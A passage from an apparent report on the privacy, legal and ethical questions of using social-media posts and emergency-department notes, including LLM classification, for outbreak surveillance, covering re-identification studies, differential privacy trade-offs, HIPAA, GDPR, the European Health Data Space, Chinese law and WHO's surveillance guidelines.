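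The text of each post also remains in the data, and searching for it may lead back to the account. *Investigating Online Discussions About Cancer Screening on Twitter (Subsequently Rebranded as X)* lists other privacy risks in a dataset with disguised usernames: a tweet's ID number leads to the tweet, replies contain other people's usernames, and the collection may include tweets that users have since deleted.

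Paraphrasing a quotation keeps a search for the exact text from finding the original, but it does less to hide other clues to the writer's identity. Those described in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* include the timing of messages and the people the writer is in contact with.

Tests of automatic rewriting have had very different results. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on whether software could identify who wrote chatbot prompts. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), a method that looked for identifying details before rewriting the text cut the number of people identified to between 0 and 7 out of 53. Masking names alone is not enough. After Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews that their models had identified, at least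 one model still identified 85.3% of them.

*Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that merging phone locations into areas 2,800 metres across reduced the share of people who could be singled out by four known places and times from 75% to 40%. With eight known places and times, the share fell only from 80% to 64%. Coarser areas therefore protect people least against someone who already knows a lot about where they have been and when, such as a former partner.

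Running a model locally, as in the Wuhan study, keeps notes away from outside companies. The Weibo team instead sent the text of posts to DeepSeek's service for labelling. A local model does not stop a curious employee from reading the notes or make them any less revealing. The Wuhan team removed names, telephone numbers and addresses by matching patterns in the text. In Palacios and colleagues' test, pattern matching alone found only 57.4% of identifiers, although short chief complaints contain far fewer identifiers than long cancer notes.

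**Hidden small counts.** Many agencies publish a symbol in place of any count below a limit, often five or ten. Readers can sometimes work out the missing number. In this invented table, the agency has hidden the count for one district:

| North | East | South | West | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | under 5 | 11 | 36 |

Subtracting the other three districts' 34 cases from the city total shows that South had two. To prevent this, the agency has to hide a second district's count or the city total. It also has to check its earlier tables, because if a running total for South rises from 23 to 24, readers can tell that there was one new case. A rule that hides every count below five also hides a cluster of four cases, however unusual it is.

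### Adding noise, and losing the cluster

Differential privacy replaces such rules with a mathematical guarantee. The agency adds a random number to each count, so that nobody can tell from the published figure whether a particular person is in the data. For any possible result, the guarantee is:

probability with the person included ≤ e^ε × probability without them

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of differential privacy, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person's data can make any published result at most about 1.65 times as likely.

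If each person adds at most one to a count, the agency can meet the guarantee by drawing the random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 at ε = 0.5, however large or small the count is.

| True weekly count | Published count, 95% of the time | Largest usual error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 394 to 406 | 1.5% |
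| 40 | 34 to 46 | 15% |
| 4 | −2 to 10 | 150% |
| 0 | −6 to 6 | |

The extra noise makes almost no difference to anyone using a count of 400 to follow a flu season, because that count would vary by about 20 from week to week by chance anyway.

The noise would usually hide a cluster of four cases. If an agency watches 200 small areas for a rare illness and none has a case, about 14 will still show four or more once the noise is added. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 tests, the agency would have to ignore counts below about 12.4, and a real cluster of four would pass that threshold less than 1% of the time. Even a cluster of nine, the number of people in New York's tainted-coffee incident, would pass only 9% of the time. Outbreaks start as small clusters, so the noise hides them when finding them would be most useful.

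Weaker privacy protection would make small clusters easier to detect. At ε = 2, the threshold could drop to 3.1 with the same false-alarm rate, and a cluster of four would pass it 92% of the time. But one person's presence in the data could then make a result up to 7.4 times as likely.

The conflict between privacy and accuracy is worse than a single count suggests, because an agency publishes many counts. If a visit appears in separate tables by area, hospital and age group, the agency has to triple the noise in each to keep the overall privacy guarantee at 0.5. Totals also become noisier if hospitals add the noise themselves. If 53 hospitals each did so before reporting, because they did not trust the health department with exact figures, the noise in the city total would have a standard deviation of about 21. Differentially private methods also exist for rewriting text, but *LLM Anonymization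 Against Agentic Re-Identification* reports that the one it tested reduced re-identification but made the text less useful.

A health department can avoid much of this conflict by running its outbreak alarms on exact counts and adding noise only to the figures it publishes. The few staff who investigate a cluster of four patients can then see all four, even though the published figure could easily be zero. The patients' privacy still depends on those staff and on how well the department controls who else can open the records.

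## When is it lawful and right to use people's words this way?

Health departments receive most emergency-department records without asking the patients, and privacy laws generally allow this because they make exceptions for disease control. A public post about a fever often falls outside health-privacy law, but its author may never have expected a health agency to read it. The emergency patient at least knew that a nurse was recording what they said for other people to use.

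### Hospital records in the United States

The main US rule, from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, hospitals and most other healthcare providers. A hospital usually needs a patient's written permission to disclose an identifiable record for purposes other than care, payment or its own operations. One exception, in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, lets the hospital give records to a public health authority with the legal power to collect them for disease control. The text, current to August 2026, lists surveillance and investigations as examples.

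This exception allows a hospital to share records but doesn't oblige it to. Any obligation comes from other laws, such as state rules on reportable diseases. Healthcare Innovation's *ONC, OCR Clarify Permitted Disclosures of PHI for Public Health Activities* quotes US officials who point out that these disclosures must also be limited to the "minimum necessary" information. A health department that only counts fevers would find it hard to justify asking for full clinical notes. One looking for patients who had handled sick poultry would have a better case, because that detail may appear only in the notes.

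Researchers who want to use emergency-department notes without asking patients normally need a review board to waive the requirement for permission. If a privacy board grants the waiver, at least one member must have no connection with the hospital or the research, and no member with a conflict of interest may take part in the review.

Separate exceptions cover disclosure to the police. A hospital may disclose records in response to a court order, a warrant or certain other formal demands. Without any of these, it may still give the police details such as a name, an address and the time of treatment to help them find a suspect, a witness or a missing person. The permitted details do not include the diagnosis.

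HIPAA generally stops applying once a record reaches a health department that is not a healthcare provider or insurer. Other federal and state laws then determine who else can see it.

### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers posts as well as hospital records. Its Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans the use of data about a person's health but lists ten exceptions. A hospital that reports to a health agency can rely on the exception for public health if EU or national law authorises the reporting and includes safeguards such as professional secrecy. A university that tests a classifier on old notes can use a similar exception for research.

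Recital 52 in the regulation's introduction, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, mentions "monitoring and alert purposes" and the control of communicable diseases. Prighter's *Processing of Special Category Data in Public Health Sector* quotes another recital, which states that public health work may have to go ahead without consent.

For posts, the relevant exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this to cover only information that people have clearly chosen to make available to an unlimited number of others. A public tweet may pass that test, but a message in a closed group for parents at one school probably would not.

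In the invented public post about "day 3 of this fever", the author also wrote that "the little one's coughing too". The child did not make that cough public, as the author did with their own illness. In Europe, a classifier that includes posts about family members, as the Weibo one does, would therefore need another exception for the data about them. The same problem arises when software infers an illness that the author never mentioned.

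The UK regulator, the ICO, explains in *What are the rules on special category data?* that an organisation relying on an exception to the ban also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, such as a public task. British law, which kept the GDPR's structure, attaches a further condition to the public health exception but not to the one for published data. A company that counts posts may therefore have one fewer legal test to meet than a health agency that receives hospital records.

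### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, will give researchers and public bodies a common way to apply for health records. It came into force on 26 March 2025, but SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health-service agency, lists implementation stages from 2027 to 2035. Most of the rules on reusing records start to apply in 2029.

An applicant will need a permit from a national health data access body. *The European Health Data Space* (de Barros, 2024) notes that patients will not have to consent, though the regulation gives them a right to opt out. The regulation also bans some uses, including decisions about jobs or insurance that harm the people whose data is used. TEHDAS2's *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) advises the access bodies on permitted and prohibited uses, but it is not legally binding.

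According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, only people named in the permit may work with the records, and only inside a secure computer system that logs their activity. They can download results such as weekly totals, but no personal data.

This arrangement would suit a team testing a classifier on notes from several countries, but it seems a poor fit for daily outbreak alerts. Some hospitals and other data holders will assess applications themselves, and the access body then has up to two months to decide. A team that found a patient with possible bird flu also couldn't download the patient's name. Live surveillance will probably still depend on national public health laws.

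### Published posts in China

In their Weibo influenza study, Chen and colleagues justify using posts by citing Articles 13 and 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law. These articles let an organisation make reasonable use of information that people have published themselves, without asking for consent. The permission ends if a person clearly refuses, and the organisation needs consent if the use would have a major effect on someone's rights or interests.

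The study's argument looks reasonable for a weekly total covering a whole province, because such a total has almost no effect on any one user. The argument would be much weaker for a list of accounts that probably belong to people with HIV. Chinese law treats medical information as sensitive and normally requires separate consent to use it, and it is unclear how this requirement fits with the permission to use published information.

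The right to refuse has little practical value if people don't know that anyone is using their posts. The study's review board waived consent because the research was retrospective and used public posts. An agency that ran the same system every day could at least announce it and offer users a way to opt out.

| | Emergency-department record | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | HIPAA protects it but allows disclosure for disease control | HIPAA does not normally apply to the author or the platform |
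| EU | Health data, which an agency can use under a public health law | Also health data, but the ban does not cover what the author clearly made public |
| China | Sensitive information | Others may make reasonable use of it unless the author refuses or the effect on them is major |

### Is visible the same as available?

The simplest argument for using posts is that people chose to publish them. Anyone can read a public tweet, so a health department that counts it learns nothing the writer was hiding.

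Critics reply that people write for a particular audience. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the idea that information should move in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Someone who says aloud on a train that they feel feverish isn't hiding it from the other passengers, but would be surprised to find the remark in a government file.

Users seem to share some of this discomfort. In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. But their answers depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. The sample was small and the questions were about research rather than outbreak detection, so the survey can't show how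 people would feel about a weekly flu count.

Patients are often more accepting. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data for research purposes* (Aitken et al., 2016) reviewed studies based on interviews and group discussions and found widespread support, on conditions that included public benefit and confidentiality. In Europe, trust in institutions and an easy way to opt out also seem to matter. People who distrust their government could reasonably object to a system that others would welcome.

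The argument about audience is strongest when an agency singles someone out by quoting a post, storing the account name or contacting the author. It is weaker when the agency only counts posts, which exposes no individual to a new audience. But counting still requires software to read each post and somebody to decide how long to keep the posts, so the agency owes users an explanation even if it does not need their consent.

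### Would asking for consent defeat the purpose?

Suppose people post 300 genuine illness reports on a platform each week, and a health department asks each person for permission to count theirs. If 10% agree, it can count 30. Chance variation rises from about 12% to 37% of the weekly count, enough to hide a substantial outbreak. People may also take days to reply, and the share who agree could change whenever flu is in the news.

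The practical case against requiring individual consent is therefore strong, but the moral case is less straightforward. WHO (2017) argues that because everyone benefits from surveillance, people have an obligation to contribute to it, even when each person benefits only a little. On this view, informed consent is not ethically necessary when the work requires "reliable, valid, complete data sets" and the right protections are in place.

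Emergency-department records can come fairly close to meeting that condition. If many patients opted out, their absence could hide a cluster. Social-media posts are always an incomplete record because most sick people don't post about their illness, so it is hard to argue that the few who post have a duty to take part. An opt-out for posts would also do little damage unless many people used it or those who did were unusually likely to post about being ill.

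Supporters of surveillance also argue that people can die when available data are ignored. WHO argues similarly about countries that lack basic surveillance, and cites the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic as an example of what can follow. The argument depends on the data giving a warning that somebody can act on. It is persuasive for hospital records in a city that has no other timely source, but much less so for social-media posts whose numbers rise and fall in the same weeks as emergency visits. If the data did not have to give a usable warning, the same argument would justify reading private messages, which might well contain more reports of illness.

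### From health monitoring to policing

Data that an agency collects to help people can later be used to punish them. WHO gives the example of HIV surveillance in countries where sex work is a crime. It also describes workplace monitoring that leads employers to dismiss workers with lung disease instead of making the workplace safer. Until the 1960s, newspapers regularly printed the names and addresses of people with feared infections.

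Carpenter and colleagues developed their method for reading opioid slang to help monitor the overdose crisis. They note that users often choose ambiguous words to avoid surveillance and censorship, and the method works partly by defeating that precaution. A health department could use the output to decide where to send overdose treatments, but the police could also use it to decide whom to investigate.

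Whether health monitoring turns into policing depends partly on what the health department keeps. The police can already read public posts, so a citywide total gives them almost nothing new. A stored list of accounts that a model has labelled as belonging to heroin users would save them a lot of work, and some of the labels would be wrong. The safest protection is not to create the list. A department that needs only totals can delete usernames and posts after counting them, so that it has none to hand over.

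Staff can't delete identifying details from the records of patients they need to contact. Under WHO's guidelines, agencies should not share identifiable data from these records with bodies likely to take action against individuals, and police and security services should usually get access only after due legal process. The American rule is looser, since it lets a hospital give the police some identifying details without a court order.

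### WHO's guidelines

PAHO's *WHO guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance* (2017) describes the 17 guidelines as the first international framework of their kind. They fill a gap in oversight. Much surveillance is not legally research, so a system that processes millions of records may never go before a research ethics committee. WHO does not want every surveillance system to go through the same review as a clinical trial, and it gives examples of lighter arrangements, including a board at Public Health Ontario in Canada that examines projects in proportion to their risk.

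WHO's 17 guidelines leave each country to decide what counts as a legitimate purpose or an unfair burden, though WHO warns that not every trade-off is acceptable. The guidelines predate LLMs, and a short final chapter on big data describes its place in surveillance as undetermined and leaves open whether private companies are obliged to share their data. WHO's *Annex 4. Ethical considerations in public health surveillance* repeats the guidelines almost unchanged and does not settle those questions.

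Five tests drawn from the guidelines give quite different results for a count of posts and for a patient whom software has flagged.

| Test | Weekly city count of symptom posts | Named patient flagged from a note |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Weak if hospital records already arrive within a day | Strong, because staff cannot test someone they cannot find |
| Proportion | Low risk if the department keeps only totals | Higher risk, so the first response should be small |
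| Benefit to those watched | Indirect, and least for groups who rarely post | Direct, if the flag comes in time for a test or treatment |
| Duty to act | Unclear, because a rise seldom points to one response | Clear, but somebody has to be on duty to read the flag |
| Openness | A public web page could explain the system | Staff should tell the patient why they are calling |

### Counting posts in a city

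In New York, the count might not pass the first test, because tweets about flu gave warning little or no earlier than the emergency-department records the city already receives. A city without such records would have more reason to try posts. WHO treats data quality as a condition of ethical use, so relying on an unvalidated index would be an ethical problem for a department as well as a technical one.

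The privacy risk is small for a citywide total as long as the department does not store account names or map neighbourhoods, so a time-limited trial seems a reasonable compromise. The department could run the count for two winters, delete the posts each week and check whether the count improves forecasts based on hospital data. If it doesn't, the department should stop. WHO asks agencies to publish the aims and duration of a surveillance system, the intended uses of the data and what people can do if the system breaks legal or ethical standards. The department could publish all of this on one web page. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the count rises, because collecting people's posts without a plan to use the result is hard to justify.

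### Flagging one patient

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with sore, red eyes, and the nurse notes that she works on an egg farm. An LLM flags the note as a possible exposure to H5N1 bird flu. The flagged note reveals much more about her than a count of posts reveals about anyone, but using it may be easier to justify. She could get a test and early treatment, and nobody can offer her either without knowing who she is. WHO accepts collecting names for outbreak investigation and contact tracing.

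The response should start small because, as in the Maryland search, the flag is probably wrong. Staff should read the note before they phone anyone, since a call would alarm most patients for no reason. If the note supports the flag, a doctor can offer a test. Only a positive result, or strong evidence of exposure, would justify tracing the woman's family and colleagues.

Timing also matters ethically, since the Maryland search came too late to help the patients it found. WHO describes a similar problem in HIV surveillance. Early surveys tested blood without giving people their results, which many considered acceptable when no treatment existed. Once treatment became available, the consensus shifted towards telling people their results and referring them for care. By the same reasoning, a hospital that can flag a treatable infection during a visit should have someone ready to respond.

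The hospital should not simply call the farm, because HIPAA lets a healthcare provider tell an employer about a worker's illness only in narrow circumstances, such as when the employer has arranged the medical examination and needs the result to meet workplace safety rules. A health authority with the legal power to do so can still warn people who may have been exposed, often without naming the patient.

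The limits on sharing also matter if the woman has no legal immigration status. WHO says a country's duty to protect health covers everyone within its borders, including undocumented workers. If the health department passed her name to immigration officers, it would break the guideline on using data against individuals. Her colleagues might then avoid the hospital, and the next case could go unnoticed.

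### Who answers for a mistake?

Privacy laws are fairly clear about who is responsible for handling the data. Under the European Health Data Space, the hospital is responsible for giving the records to the access body, the access body for its own processing, and the permit holder for the analysis. People whose rights or interests are harmed can complain to the access body. In the United States, a patient can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services about a HIPAA violation, but cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

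Those rules don't settle who is responsible when everyone handles the data lawfully but the software is wrong. A classifier might blame a restaurant for food poisoning that began elsewhere, or miss a patient with measles. The software company could say it sold only a screening tool, the hospital could say it followed the instructions, and the health department could say it relied on the hospital. The American Medical Association has called for clear accountability for AI in clinical care, but clinical care doesn't include a restaurant wrongly blamed for food poisoning.

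It seems fairest to hold the organisation that acts on an alarm responsible for that action. A department that closes a restaurant should be able to show what evidence it had besides the alarm, and the owner should have a quick way to appeal. The company that supplies the software should answer for false claims about accuracy and for changes it makes without warning. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who choose, deploy and monitor AI tools have the most direct influence over whether those tools widen racial disparities. Runquist assigns specific decisions to each leadership role and provides a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses.

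An investigation also needs records. If the company behind a model changes it, as DeepSeek did after the Weibo study, a health department that has closed a business may be unable to check its original decision. It would need to keep the text that triggered the alarm, the model's version and output, and the name of the person who approved the response. Keeping these records conflicts with deleting data quickly, so it makes sense to keep them in full only for alarms that lead to action.

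Compensation can help when a justified response still harms people. WHO mentions that Taiwan gave people in quarantine the equivalent of $147 during the SARS outbreak. A health department could pay workers who lose wages while waiting for a test result, which might also make them more willing to come forward.

### The 2026 call for oversight

In September 2026 two American physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, published an essay on these problems in the *American Journal of Public Health*. According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they think agencies are adopting many AI tools while regulation is fragmented and testing standards are uneven. They also worry about commercial data such as phone locations, which people may not realise a health agency can use.

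APHA's *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance for Ethical Implementation* (2026) lists recommendations for human oversight of major decisions, and for national standards for transparency and for testing whether tools work equally well for different groups. It also lists continuous checks for bias, local validation and protection of communities' control over their own data. Adirim describes the most fundamental problem as "structural rather than technical".

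The essay is an argument about policy and does not show that these measures reduce harm. Some of them would be fairly easy to apply to outbreak detection. A national standard could require developers to report how many true cases a classifier misses in each age group and language, which would reveal gaps that an overall accuracy figure hides. Local validation would show whether a model misreads one hospital's abbreviations.

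Human oversight is harder to get right. If staff have stopped taking alarms seriously, their approval adds little protection. Oversight is more likely to work if agencies reserve it for the few decisions that affect identifiable people or businesses, and give the person responsible enough time and information to disagree with the software.
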